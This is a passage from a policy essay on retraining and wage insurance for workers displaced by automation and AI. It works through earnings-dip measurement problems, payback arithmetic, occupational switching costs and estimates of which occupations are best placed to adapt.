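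It also doesn't train workers directly. Early supporters hoped it would encourage people to move into growing industries and learn there. More than 60 per cent of the workers who found jobs changed industry within three years, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so than ineligible ones. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more time to benefit from changing industry.

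Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, concluded from Virginia's records that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. They compared workers in their early fifties with workers in their late forties. According to a later paper, this method understates the effects of wage insurance.

The lack of vacancies is a more serious problem. Wage insurance gives people a reason to take a job, which is useless if nobody is hiring. Workers in the American programme lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013, when jobs were hard to find, and the programme worked about as well in places with high unemployment as elsewhere. But those places still had some vacancies. If the number of openings were fixed, eligible workers who returned to work sooner would take jobs that others would have filled. Training has the same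 weakness unless it prepares people for jobs that employers can't fill.

In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022), the political philosopher Tom Parr bases his case for retraining on people's own attitudes to the risk of losing work to a machine. He concludes that governments must offer retraining as well as benefits to people whom machines replace. His argument doesn't assume that work is good in itself, so it should appeal to people who think the state shouldn't promote employment. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) mainly covers financial support, on the grounds that money is the easier problem to solve, but describes such support as insufficient.

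### Paying people while they train

Governments can also pay people while they study. The table covers three years for the 52-year-old man. It assumes that the course is free and lasts a year, that he earns nothing during it, and that it raises his later pay by 8 per cent, the long-run gain for men aged 35 and over in Washington State. Unemployment benefits replace half of his old pay.

| What he does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
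|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $38,000 job, no help | $38,000 | $38,000 | $38,000 | $114,000 |
| Takes the job with wage insurance | $44,000 | $42,000 | $38,000 | $124,000 |
| Trains on 26 weeks of benefits | $12,500 | $41,000 | $41,000 | $94,500 |
| Trains on 52 weeks of benefits | $25,000 | $41,000 | $41,000 | $107,000 |

If the 8 per cent gain lasted, training on 26 weeks of benefits would put him ahead of wage insurance only at age 64. With a full year of benefits, he would be ahead at 60. A 35-year-old on the same figures would be ahead by age 48 even with the shorter benefits. This supports giving older workers a real choice of wage insurance, while paying younger ones enough to get through a course.

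TAA shows that income support and free tuition together can lead many more people to train. Fewer than half of the workers it covered entered training, but that was a far higher share than the 4 per cent of claimants who enrolled in Ohio, where most had only ordinary benefits. The two groups of workers differed, and TAA made training a condition of its longer benefits, so the gap can't all be credited to the money.

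Sperling thinks many people avoid retraining because they doubt it will lead to a good job and don't want to pay for childcare to find out. He favours apprenticeships, courses designed with employers, and schemes that let people work part-time while the government pays for their training. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining together, partly to rebuild union membership.

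There is less evidence on whether income support helps people finish retraining. It should, because ordinary unemployment benefits run out halfway through a year's course, and someone with rent to pay may then take the first job available. But TAA's extended pay lasted only as long as the worker stayed in training, so some people may have stayed just to keep receiving it. A trial could measure the effect of income support by offering everyone the same free course and covering living costs for only half of them.

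## How earnings dips distort the evidence and delay the payoff

People who enrol in a training course have usually just had a fall in earnings, and they usually earn less while they study than they otherwise could have. The fall before the course, called the Ashenfelter dip, makes it hard to measure the course's effect. The loss of earnings during the course, called the lock-in effect, delays the point at which it pays for itself. Advocates and sceptics of retraining often disagree because researchers dealt with these two falls differently or stopped measuring at different times.

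### The fall before enrolment

Orley Ashenfelter came across the earnings dip in the 1970s while running a Labor Department office that had to find out whether the Manpower Development and Training Act had raised its participants' incomes. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls linking the programme's records to Social Security earnings data, which was new at the time, and comparing the trainees with a random sample of workers.

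The trainees earned less than the comparison group both before and after the programme, so comparing the two groups' pay directly would have shown little about its effect. Ashenfelter instead subtracted the change in the comparison group's pay from the change in the trainees' pay over the same years, a method economists now call *difference-in-differences*. But the trainees' pay had tended to fall sharply before they enrolled, so his estimate depended on which year he counted as "before". He reported this fall in 1978, using data on people who had started training in 1964, and researchers have since seen it in many other programmes.

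The dip in earnings before enrolment is unsurprising, because programme staff had instructions to enrol people who had recently struggled to find or keep work, and those people were also the keenest to join. Eligibility rules can add to the dip. JTPA, for example, admitted people whose family income had been low for the previous six months, so many of those who qualified had recently lost income.

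Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year, loses her job and makes only $28,000 in the year she enrols. After the course she earns $36,000 a year. Without it she would have found other work and earned $34,000, so the course adds $2,000 a year. Suppose also that workers who kept their jobs earned $40,000 a year until she enrolled and $41,000 afterwards. The table shows four estimates of the course's effect, each from a different comparison.

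| What the researcher compares | Calculation | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay after the course and in the year she enrolled | $36,000 − $28,000 | $8,000 |
| The same change, less the change for workers who kept their jobs | $8,000 − $1,000 | $7,000 |
| The change since before she lost her job, less the change for workers who kept theirs | −$4,000 − $1,000 | −$5,000 |
| Her pay and that of an untrained worker whose pay fell in the same way | $36,000 − $34,000 | $2,000 |

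The before-and-after comparison puts the course's effect at $8,000 because it includes $6,000 of recovery that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the change in earnings for workers who kept their jobs barely corrects this, since they had no loss to recover from. Using the $40,000 year as the baseline makes a useful course look harmful, because it counts a loss that came before the course as an effect of the course.

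### How much the base year matters

Ashenfelter and Card (1984), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training*, found the same problem in real records. They compared about 3,000 men who entered federal training in 1976 with men of similar ages from a national survey. The training was provided under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, which came between the 1962 programme and JTPA. The last column below shows the estimated effect on 1978 pay for each base year. All amounts are in 1967 dollars.

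| Year | Trainees' average pay | Comparison group's average pay | Estimated effect with this base year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $2,102 | $3,178 | −$1,111 |
| 1972 | $2,621 | $4,078 | −$729 |
| 1974 | $2,785 | $4,979 | $9 |
| 1975 | $1,898 | $4,869 | $785 |
| 1976 (training) | $1,959 | $5,238 | |
| 1978 | $3,052 | $5,238 | |

Every row uses the same men, records and final year, but the estimate ranges from a large loss to a large gain. The dip explains the jump between 1974 and 1975, when the trainees' pay fell by almost a third, but not the differences among the earlier rows. The trainees were also falling steadily behind. The gap between the two groups doubled from about $1,100 in 1970 to about $2,200 in 1974, before the worst of the dip.

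The economists James Heckman and Richard Robb had suggested a way to correct for the dip. If people enrol when their pay is at its lowest, and the dip fades as fast as it developed, researchers can compare earnings the same number of years before and after the low point. When Ashenfelter and Card tried this, the result depended on which year's earnings had led people to enrol. If it was 1976, the right comparison was between 1974 and 1978, and training had no effect. If it was 1975, the right comparison was between 1972 and 1978, and training lowered earnings by $729 a year. They could not tell from the records which year was right.

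Ashenfelter and Card then built models that let each man's pay grow at its own rate. Their estimates for men ranged from a loss of $1,160 a year to a gain of $747, depending on the year of selection and whether they allowed for separate growth rates. The estimates for women were gains of $300 to $700 in every version. This is fairly good evidence that the programme helped women, but the study can't show whether it helped men.

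The Washington college studies had a similar problem. Jacobson and colleagues found that the pay of workers who went on to earn many college credits, especially in non-technical subjects, had grown more slowly before they enrolled than their age, education and industry would suggest. Allowing for each worker's own rate of growth raised the estimated gains, most of all for non-technical courses. The correction is sensible, but if a researcher projects a few bad years into the future, any ordinary recovery will look like a benefit of training.

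### What random assignment showed about the other methods

Ashenfelter concluded that random assignment was the only transparent and credible solution, and he called for it at a conference in 1974, when the idea was very controversial. LaLonde's 1986 paper, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, strongly supported him. It compared the result of a randomised trial of a jobs programme with the estimates economists would have produced without random assignment, and found that many of their methods failed to reproduce the trial's result.

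The National JTPA Study later showed how earnings change after the dip without intervention. Its control group had applied for training but lost the random draw, so its members had been through the same fall in earnings as the trainees. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, reports that their average pay returned to its old level within six months of the draw, then kept growing among women and young people. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of that recovery and growth to the programme. Smith thinks this helps explain why early evaluations of federal training found such large gains.

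Difference-in-differences also overstated the gains. Smith and Heckman tried it with two comparison groups: eligible people in the same towns who had not enrolled, and people from a national survey. The estimate using the local group was closer to the trial's result, but both estimates were far from it. Neither group had gone through an earnings dip, so most of their members did not have the earnings recovery that the control group had.

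Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that recent changes in whether someone was working predicted enrolment in training better than pay alone, though this was less true for adult men. People who had just become unemployed were the most likely to enrol. A woman who earned $28,000 because she lost a $40,000 job in September looks the same in an annual pay record as a woman who has earned $28,000 for years, but only the first will probably see her earnings recover. Heckman and Smith matched trainees with non-trainees who had similar recent changes in employment, which removed much of the bias in estimates of training's effect. They also suggest that people often use training programmes to look for work, which would explain why the newly unemployed join.

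Whether a dip appears also depends on how earnings are recorded. One of Smith's surveys asked people for their usual hours and their starting and finishing wages in each job, and it showed no dip among adults eligible for JTPA. Another asked about pay every month and showed a clear dip, which disappeared when Smith averaged the monthly figures over each job. A study that relies on people's recollection of past jobs can therefore miss the dip it needs to correct for.

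Methods have improved since LaLonde's test. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) reviewed 207 evaluations of training, job search assistance and subsidised jobs. It found that randomised and non-randomised studies gave similar results on average after allowing for differences in programmes and participants. Their results for the share of people in work differed by less than one percentage point. That is reassuring about the field as a whole, but a single study can still be badly wrong, and errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

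### What matching misses for displaced workers

Displaced workers are harder to match than the poor applicants in the JTPA trial because much of their loss is permanent. In the example above, the woman would have regained only $6,000 of her $12,000 loss without training. A researcher has to estimate how much of each trainee's loss is permanent, and past pay gives only a rough indication.

Comparing people who have all asked for help can reduce the problem. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, 2024) does this for more than 76,000 people who registered with the WIA programme in two states between 1999 and 2005. It compares those who received training with those who received only counselling or other services, using quarterly pay for the three years before and after registration. Only the poor adults clearly gained from training. Displaced workers who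 trained did worse throughout in one state, while in the other they did worse at first and marginally better later.

The estimates changed little when the team added the earliest of the three years of pay or details about the worker's last employer, such as its size and staff turnover. Adding information on local labour markets did change them. Difference-in-differences gave broadly the same results as matching, which suggests that fixed traits such as ability and motivation weren't distorting the comparison much.

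But a displaced worker's decision to train may depend on a recent change that past earnings don't reflect. Suppose an insurer dismisses a claims clerk and a sales agent in the same month. Both are 45 and have earned the same for ten years. The agent has clients who will follow her to another insurer. The clerk's occupation is disappearing, so he enrols in a course. A researcher who matched the two on age and past earnings would treat the agent's quick recovery as what the clerk would have achieved without training, and would conclude that the course harmed him.

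This kind of error could be common in studies of AI. AI takes over particular tasks, so it affects some occupations in a firm much more than others, but wage records usually give the employer's industry and not the worker's occupation. If people from the worst-hit occupations are more likely to retrain, matching workers on these records will make retraining look less effective than it is. Recording each person's occupation when they claim unemployment benefits would reduce the error, and assigning training places by lottery would reduce it further.

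### The income lost during the course

Even a perfect comparison can mislead if it ends too soon because, as Card and colleagues explain, the lock-in effect usually leaves trainees behind the comparison group just after a course. Some countries' rules strengthen this effect. German jobseekers who take a course, for instance, are often exempt from the job-search requirements that apply to other people on unemployment benefits.

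Trainees give up the wages from the job they could have had instead. Someone who would have been unemployed anyway gives up little, which may be one reason that, in Card and colleagues' review, training helped the long-term unemployed more than people who had just started claiming benefits.

One German study in the review weakly supports the idea that people should look for work first and train only if they don't find any. Courses lasting about seven and a half months raised men's chances of having a job one to two years later by 5 percentage points if they enrolled within three months of losing their jobs, and by 9 points if they waited seven months or more. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and there was no steady pattern for women. Waiting also costs income, and a displaced worker with a mortgage may not be able to wait half a year and then study.

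### When the gains arrive

Card and colleagues grouped the results by how long after the programme they were measured. The table shows the average effect on the share of participants in work, in percentage points.

| Time since the programme ended | Training | Job search assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one year | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| One to two years | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| More than two years | 6.7 | 1.1 |

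An evaluator who stopped after one year would find little difference between them, but after two years training is well ahead. For scale, American men with a two-year college degree were about 10 percentage points more likely to be working in 2015 than men who had only finished high school.

The studies that followed people for longer could have covered better programmes, so Card and colleagues also tracked the same programmes and participants over time. The average effect of training still rose between the first and second years, then hardly changed. For subsidised jobs in private firms, most of the apparent rise disappeared, which suggests that differences between studies had produced it.

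The figures leave out income lost during the programme because they count only from when it ends, and most of the studies don't report what the programme cost. The estimates for training beyond two years rest on only 35 results. Nearly a third of all the estimates in the review come from Germany, and fewer than 7 per cent from the United States.

News reports have repeated the review's finding that such programmes work less well for older workers, but "older" here means 25 and over, so the finding provides almost no evidence about people near retirement. Card and colleagues also found no advantage for programmes longer than nine months, but most studies in the review followed people for no more than about three years. Displaced workers may still need long courses, since TAA's gains took ten years to disappear and, according to Hyman, faded only in states where training was short.

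### Payback and skill life

Whether a course leaves a worker better off depends on the extra pay it brings, how long that lasts, and what the worker gave up to get it:

Net gain = g₁/(1 + r) + g₂/(1 + r)² + … + gₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ − Y − F

Here g₁ is the extra pay in the first year after the course, g₂ the extra pay in the second, and so on. The skill life, n, is the number of years the extra pay lasts. Y is the income given up during the course, F is any fees the worker pays, and r is the interest rate after inflation. Unlike the earlier formula for the Washington studies, this one allows the yearly gain to change.

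Suppose a worker gives up $10,000 in pay to take a free course. Afterwards she earns $15,000 a year more than she otherwise would have at first, but the gain shrinks evenly to zero over eight years. Ignoring interest, she gains half of $15,000 times eight, or $60,000, which leaves her $50,000 ahead. That is about the total Hyman found for TAA after ten years. Interest at 4 per cent would reduce her net gain to about $44,000.

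A starting gain of $15,000 is generous, since it would be 30 per cent of a $50,000 salary. The table also shows results for a starting gain of $5,000, or 10 per cent. The payback period starts at the end of the course.

| Skill life | Net gain, starting at $15,000 a year | Payback period | Net gain, starting at $5,000 a year | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years | $50,000 | 8 months | $10,000 | 2 years 4 months |
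| Four years | $20,000 | 9 months | $0 | 4 years |
| Two years | $5,000 | 10 months | −$5,000 | Never |

With the larger starting gain, shortening the skill life from eight years to two cuts the benefit by nine-tenths but delays payback by only two months. Most of the money comes after the worker has broken even, so a short payback period doesn't guarantee that training was a good investment. With the smaller gain, the worker needs a skill life of more than four years to come out ahead.

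### What taxpayers add to the bill

The worker in the table paid no fees, but TAA spent about $10,000 a year on a worker's training for up to two years. A public cost of $20,000 would reduce the total gain to society in the $15,000 case from $50,000 to $30,000 if the skills last eight years, and to zero if they last four. If they last two years, society loses $15,000. On these figures, a course could therefore benefit the worker but cost society more than it returns.

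Income support, by contrast, moves money from taxpayers to the trainee, so its main cost to society is the economic damage done by the taxes that pay for it.

Hyman notes that his estimate of TAA's return to society leaves out some side effects. Training may save public money by keeping some people off disability benefits, but firms may lay off more workers if they know those workers qualify for help. He thinks the savings are probably larger than the cost of the extra layoffs, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound.

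### A worker aged 58

How much it matters that an older worker has fewer years left to benefit depends on whether the gain lasts.

Suppose a woman enrols in a course at 58, finishes at 59 and retires at 65. If the course raises her earnings by $5,000 a year permanently, she collects $30,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead after giving up $10,000 to train. A man who enrols at 35 and also retires at 65 collects $145,000 and comes out $135,000 ahead. If the gain instead starts at $5,000 a year and fades steadily to zero over eight years, he comes out $10,000 ahead and she comes out $8,750 ahead, because she misses only the last two years, when the gain is small. If the gain fades to zero within six years, they end up with the same net amount.

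The usual argument for training younger workers first therefore depends on the gains lasting, as they seemed to in Washington and Ohio. If AI makes new skills obsolete within a few years, there is less reason to turn older workers away, though training is also worth less to everyone.

The bigger obstacle for many older workers is the income they give up. If the 58-year-old woman turned down a $38,000 job to study, she would be only about $18,000 ahead by the time she retired, even with the generous $15,000 gain and an eight-year skill life. With a four-year skill life, she would be $8,000 worse off.

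### What AI could change

AI could affect skill life, course length and the speed of hiring.

The skill life of many courses will probably get shorter. In the $15,000 case, each year of skill life is worth $7,500, so losing one costs the worker almost as much as the income given up to train. Courses for routine office work look most at risk, as they probably were under TAA. Skills may last longer in jobs where AI does the paperwork and a person still has to do the rest, as in much of nursing. Workers would do well to ask how soon AI could do the job a course leads to, as well as what it pays now.

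A short skill life may also mean retraining more than once. If a course takes one year and the skills last eight, a worker completes one cycle in nine years and gains $50,000. If the skills last only two years, the worker completes three cycles in the same nine years, gains $15,000 in total, and spends a third of the time in class.

AI tutors might also shorten courses by teaching some material faster, or let people study around a job so that they give up less pay. Halving a one-year course would save the worker $5,000, which makes up for losing eight months of skill life. But faster teaching couldn't make up for a fall in skill life from eight years to four. That would cost the worker $30,000, and even a course that took no time would save only $10,000. Shorter courses may also teach skills that fade sooner, as Hyman suspected of TAA's courses.

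AI's effect on the speed of hiring is less clear. Skills can go out of date while a graduate looks for work. If the woman with the two-year skill life needs six months to find a job, she misses about $6,600 of extra pay and ends up $1,600 behind instead of $5,000 ahead. With an eight-year skill life, the same delay would still leave her almost $43,000 ahead. But when hiring is slow, people also give up less by studying, because they would have struggled to find work anyway. The worst outcome is for hiring to slow between enrolment and graduation. Courses that lead to a job an employer has already agreed to offer, as some apprenticeships do, protect trainees from that and become more valuable as skill life shortens.

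## What it costs to change occupation or industry

Most of the courses described so far prepare people for a different occupation, and changing occupation has a cost of its own. Economists use the term *switching cost* for quantities of very different sizes. One is how much more pay displaced workers lose when they take up a new kind of work than when they return to the old kind, which is about 6 or 7 per cent of wages at first. Another is an estimate based on how rarely people change industry, which can be six years' wages. This estimate does not measure money that workers actually lose, and treating it that way would make retraining look hopeless. The term can also mean the time it takes to become established in a new occupation.

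### What switchers lose in pay

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2021) compares displaced workers who changed occupation with those who did not, using US government surveys conducted every two years from 1984 to 2018. The sample was almost 25,000 workers who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and found another. Among those who lost their jobs outside a recession, workers who returned to their old occupation earned about 4 per cent less a week than before, after inflation, and those who changed occupation earned about 10 per cent less. For jobs lost in a recession, the figures were about 9 and 15 per cent. These losses are smaller than those in the Pennsylvania and Washington studies, partly because everyone in the sample had found full-time work again.

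Between 45 and 67 per cent of the workers had changed occupation, depending on how finely Huckfeldt divided jobs into occupations. In a separate survey that followed people for many years, the earnings of workers who stayed in their occupation recovered within four years, while those who switched still earned markedly less after ten.

Almost all of the extra loss fell on people who moved to a lower-paying occupation, and many switchers did not. Forsythe (2018) found that nearly a third of displaced workers moved up the occupational ladder. Workers who had earned little for their occupation before the layoff tended to move down, while those who had earned a lot tended to move up. So part of the gap between switchers and stayers probably comes from differences between the two groups that existed before the layoff. A weak performer who switched might also have lost pay by staying in the same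 occupation. Some stayers may also have gone back to their old employer, which Huckfeldt's main survey does not show.

Economists have disagreed about whether the skills people lose when they switch are tied mainly to their industry or their occupation. Derek Neal argued in *Industry-Specific Human Capital* (1995) that many skills are specific to an industry, because displaced workers who changed industry lost more pay than similar workers who stayed. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (2009), Kambourov and Manovskii found that time with an industry or employer matters relatively little after accounting for time in the occupation. They also found that five years in an occupation are associated with wages 12 to 20 per cent higher. On their figures, between $5,400 and $8,300 of the pay of a man who earns $50,000 after five years in his occupation comes from his experience there.

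A course can teach a displaced worker the content of a new occupation, but he starts it without years of practice. That may be one reason the gains from college in Washington and Ohio took so long to build up.

### Why some estimates run to several years' wages

Artuc, Chaudhuri and McLaren (2010), in *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment*, estimated that changing industry cost American workers more than six times the average annual wage. They calculated how high the cost must be to explain why so few workers moved to better-paid industries, using wage differences between industries and the number of workers who changed industry each year from the mid-1970s to 2001. They did not measure how workers' pay changed after a move. Dix-Carneiro (2014), in *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Dynamics*, applied a more detailed model to Brazil and put the median cost at between 1.4 and 2.7 times the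 average annual wage, with large differences between people.

Bartik (2018) used two local shocks in the United States to estimate the cost of changing place, industry and occupation. Competition from China lowered earnings by 4 per cent for workers already living in the areas it hit, and the fracking boom raised them by 7 per cent for those already living in fracking areas. If people could move freely, workers would have left the areas hit by Chinese competition and moved into the fracking areas until the gaps closed. Bartik's model can explain the gaps only if such a change costs several times annual income on average.

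A simplified version of the calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose two industries offer equally good prospects. Moving costs C on average, measured in years of wages, but each worker also has personal reasons for or against moving that change from year to year, such as a friend's offer of a job or a child starting school. The spread of these reasons is ν (the Greek letter nu), also in years of wages. In the standard model,

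share of workers who move each year = 1 / (1 + e^(C/ν))

where e is about 2.72. If 3 per cent of workers move each year, C/ν must be about 3.5. The number of people who move therefore fixes only the ratio of C to ν. To find C itself, economists look at how strongly people respond to pay. If many move as soon as another industry pays more, personal reasons can't matter much, so ν is small. If few respond, ν must be large, and C has to be large as well to keep the share at 3 per cent. With ν at half a year's wages, C is 1.7 years' wages. With ν at 1.9 years' wages, C is 6.6. American workers respond weakly to differences in pay between industries, and that is what makes the estimate so high.

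People change industry every day for far less than six years' wages. Taken literally, that estimate would mean someone earning $50,000 needs more than $300,000 to move. People who move in a given year mostly have a strong personal reason to, so they give up much less than the average. The estimate also includes everything else that keeps people where they are, such as liking the work, having a partner with a job nearby, not knowing about vacancies, or finding no employer willing to hire them. A training grant would do nothing about several of these.

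The figures have some bearing on mass displacement. People who change industry by choice can wait for a good time to move. Laid-off workers can't, so their costs are likely to be closer to the average than those of voluntary movers. However, part of the estimated cost is attachment to the present job, which a displaced worker has already lost.

Artuc and colleagues also found that workers in industries facing import competition can gain from the removal of tariffs even though their wages fall, because many of them will later move to other industries where pay has risen. This gain depends on higher pay in other industries, which is less certain if AI affects many of them at once.

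### How long the move takes

A move can involve a job search, a course and then several years of catching up. Students in Ohio earned less than their matches for about two years, and the Danish degrees took three to four years. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite research by Frank Neffke and colleagues on displaced workers. Those who moved to jobs that demanded more skill reached the earnings they would have had without displacement within seven years, but those who moved to jobs that demanded less skill never did.

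People who move up are likely to be the more able ones, so a course that moved everyone up would not produce the same recovery for all. Still, the direction of the move is the most useful way to think about what retraining could add. More than half of displaced workers may change occupation even without training, so training is worthwhile if it leads to a better occupation than they would have found on their own.

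### When technology changes the old occupation

The estimates so far cover job loss for any reason. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used the text of nearly all online job advertisements to measure how much employers' demands for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then linked this to displaced workers' pay before and after the layoff. Workers from the occupations that had changed most had the largest earnings losses.

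Employers were still creating jobs in these occupations, but the new jobs required skills that the displaced workers lacked, so the workers moved to lower-paid occupations that could use the skills they had. In their summary of the research, Braxton and Taska say that people leaving the most exposed occupations account for the result, and suggest that encouraging retraining during unemployment may help. If they are right, some workers need a fairly short course to update their skills for their own occupation, which would save them the cost of switching. Occupations with fast-growing software demands may differ from others in ways that also affect pay, so the 45 per cent figure is better read as a sign that technology matters a good deal than as a precise share.

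Swedish evidence points to much smaller losses. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues used American government career guides to identify occupations whose employment had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, then followed Swedes who had worked in those occupations in 1985. By 2013 these workers had earned about 5 per cent less in total than people of similar age, sex, education, income and location in other occupations, a loss of about 17 months' pay over 28 years. Compared with similar people in similar occupations and industries, they had earned only about 2 per cent less.

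The losses were uneven. Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent, or two to three years' pay. Unemployment accounted for roughly a third of the working time lost by people in declining occupations, and retraining for just under a tenth.

Edin and colleagues give several reasons why their estimated losses are smaller than those from mass layoffs. An occupation can shrink through retirement and reduced hiring, so many people change jobs without becoming unemployed, and the local economy doesn't suffer as it does when a factory closes. Their average covers everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who never lost a job. Sweden also spends heavily on helping jobseekers, though the same team found similarly modest losses in the United States, where their estimates were less precise.

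With AI, the pace of an occupation's decline probably matters most. A fall of a quarter in employment over thirty years is less than 1 per cent a year, and more workers than that retire each year. An employer that replaced a quarter of its clerks with AI in two years could not rely on retirement to make the cuts.

Change came faster in the telephone industry. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced operators with dial equipment across more than half of the US network, one city at a time. Operators held about 2 per cent of women's jobs, roughly office clerks' share of all American jobs in 2017 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020, *Answering the Call of Automation*). After a city switched to dialling, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross compared operators in these cities with operators elsewhere, and with women in other jobs who were similar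 in age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and traced them all in the census ten years later.

Operators aged 26 and over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in work a decade after the change, according to the published version of the study (2024). Because of the change, operators of all ages who were still working were about 11 points more likely to have switched occupation or industry and about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Very few had moved to other telephone jobs or to private switchboards, the most obvious places to use their skills. Women who came of working age later had less trouble because they found jobs as typists, secretaries and restaurant staff instead.

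The census did not record income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross had to estimate pay from what each occupation typically paid. They can't show how much any individual operator lost or what happened between censuses. Many women then also left work when they married, which makes the effect on the average operator smaller than it might be today. But experienced operators still did worse when this one occupation was automated quickly, even though the economy was creating other jobs for similar women.

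### Who is best placed to move

Manning and Aguirre tried to work out which American workers could cope with such a loss if AI caused it. They built an index of *adaptive capacity* for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 per cent of the workforce, from four measures:

- Savings: the typical worker's wealth without home, business or vehicles, and after unsecured debt.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or that the government expects to grow.
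- Location: how densely populated with workers the places are where people in the occupation live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 and over, which lowers the score.

They put the four measures on a common scale, gave them equal weight and ranked the results. A score of 30 means workers in the occupation are on average better placed than 30 per cent of American workers. They then compared the index with a score for AI exposure, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model of GPT-4's generation could help a person do twice as fast.

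Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86 per cent of this group are women, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

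| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 60% | 97 | 200,000 |
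| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

The result depends heavily on savings. Across occupations, AI exposure is much more closely correlated with savings (0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with transferable skills (0.23). The four measures count equally, so large savings can offset narrow skills. Savings help people pay the rent, but there is little evidence in the research Manning and Aguirre review that they lead to better-paid work. Severance pay worth two months' wages let people search for longer without noticeably raising their later pay, and studies of longer unemployment benefits found that later pay rose by 0.5 per cent in Austria and fell in Germany. It is safer to conclude that the 26.5 million could get through a period without work than that they could regain their old pay.

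The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. In an example from Manning and colleagues, a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries gets the same very high score as a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market.

Their most important caveat is that the evidence behind the index comes from local layoffs, which left related occupations mostly unchanged. The measure of transferable skills counts a similar occupation as one that displaced workers could move into even if AI threatens it too, except to the extent that the government's growth forecasts already account for that threat.

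### A claims clerk and a software engineer

Suppose an insurer starts using an AI system to process claims and dismisses a 50-year-old clerk who earns $40,000. Huckfeldt's averages suggest she would lose about $1,600 a year if she found the same work at another insurer. But other insurers can buy the same system, so she would probably have to change occupation, at an average loss of about $4,000 a year.

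The jobs most similar to hers, in general office work, reception and medical administration, are also all in the most exposed quarter. Like the telephone operators, she may find that the obvious next job is declining too. She could take work that AI affects less, such as child care, but Manning and Aguirre note that conditions there could change if many clerks did the same. More applicants would tend to hold down pay.

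A year-long course that spared her the whole $4,000 loss would cost her about $36,000 in forgone pay. She would be 60 before she broke even, ignoring interest and any benefits. Income support during the course would help her a lot, as would a shorter course leading to an occupation that needs the same patience with forms and upset customers.

A software engineer has more savings, more employers nearby and skills that many occupations value, and Manning and colleagues rate software developers as well prepared for displacement. Computer programmers score only moderately among highly exposed occupations, because their skills are more specialised or they are older. The jobs an engineer could most easily move to, such as web development, testing and security analysis, are also highly exposed to AI. If AI takes over programming in general, this wide choice of similar jobs is the advantage an engineer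 is most likely to lose.

Even if the occupation survives, some engineers could lose out. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the text of patents to separate technologies that replace workers' tasks from technologies that make workers more productive. The first kind lowered earnings and raised the risk of job loss for all exposed workers. The second raised employment and total pay in the occupation, but older and highly paid workers tended to lose out. AI coding tools could be either kind. If they are the second, a senior engineer whose expertise is in the old way of working is at more risk than a junior one, and a course in the new tools would be the sensible response.

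If AI replaces their work, a software engineer can better afford a long course than a clerk can, but few occupations open to someone after a year's study pay as much as software engineering. Evidence on whether education protects displaced workers from wage losses is mixed. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 per cent of their wages and high school dropouts only 3 per cent, while another found smaller losses among the better educated.

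### Whether AI makes new work easier to enter

AI might also lower the cost of switching by making up for some of the experience that newcomers lack. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. With it, agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly changed. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

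For a displaced worker, that could mean fewer months as a slow and poorly paid beginner, and perhaps a shorter course beforehand. The study shows faster learning on the job, but the agents had already been hired and trained, so it doesn't show that employers will take on people from other occupations. The agents' job is also one that people learn quickly, so the study is weak evidence about work such as nursing, where a newcomer needs a licence and supervised practice however good the software is.

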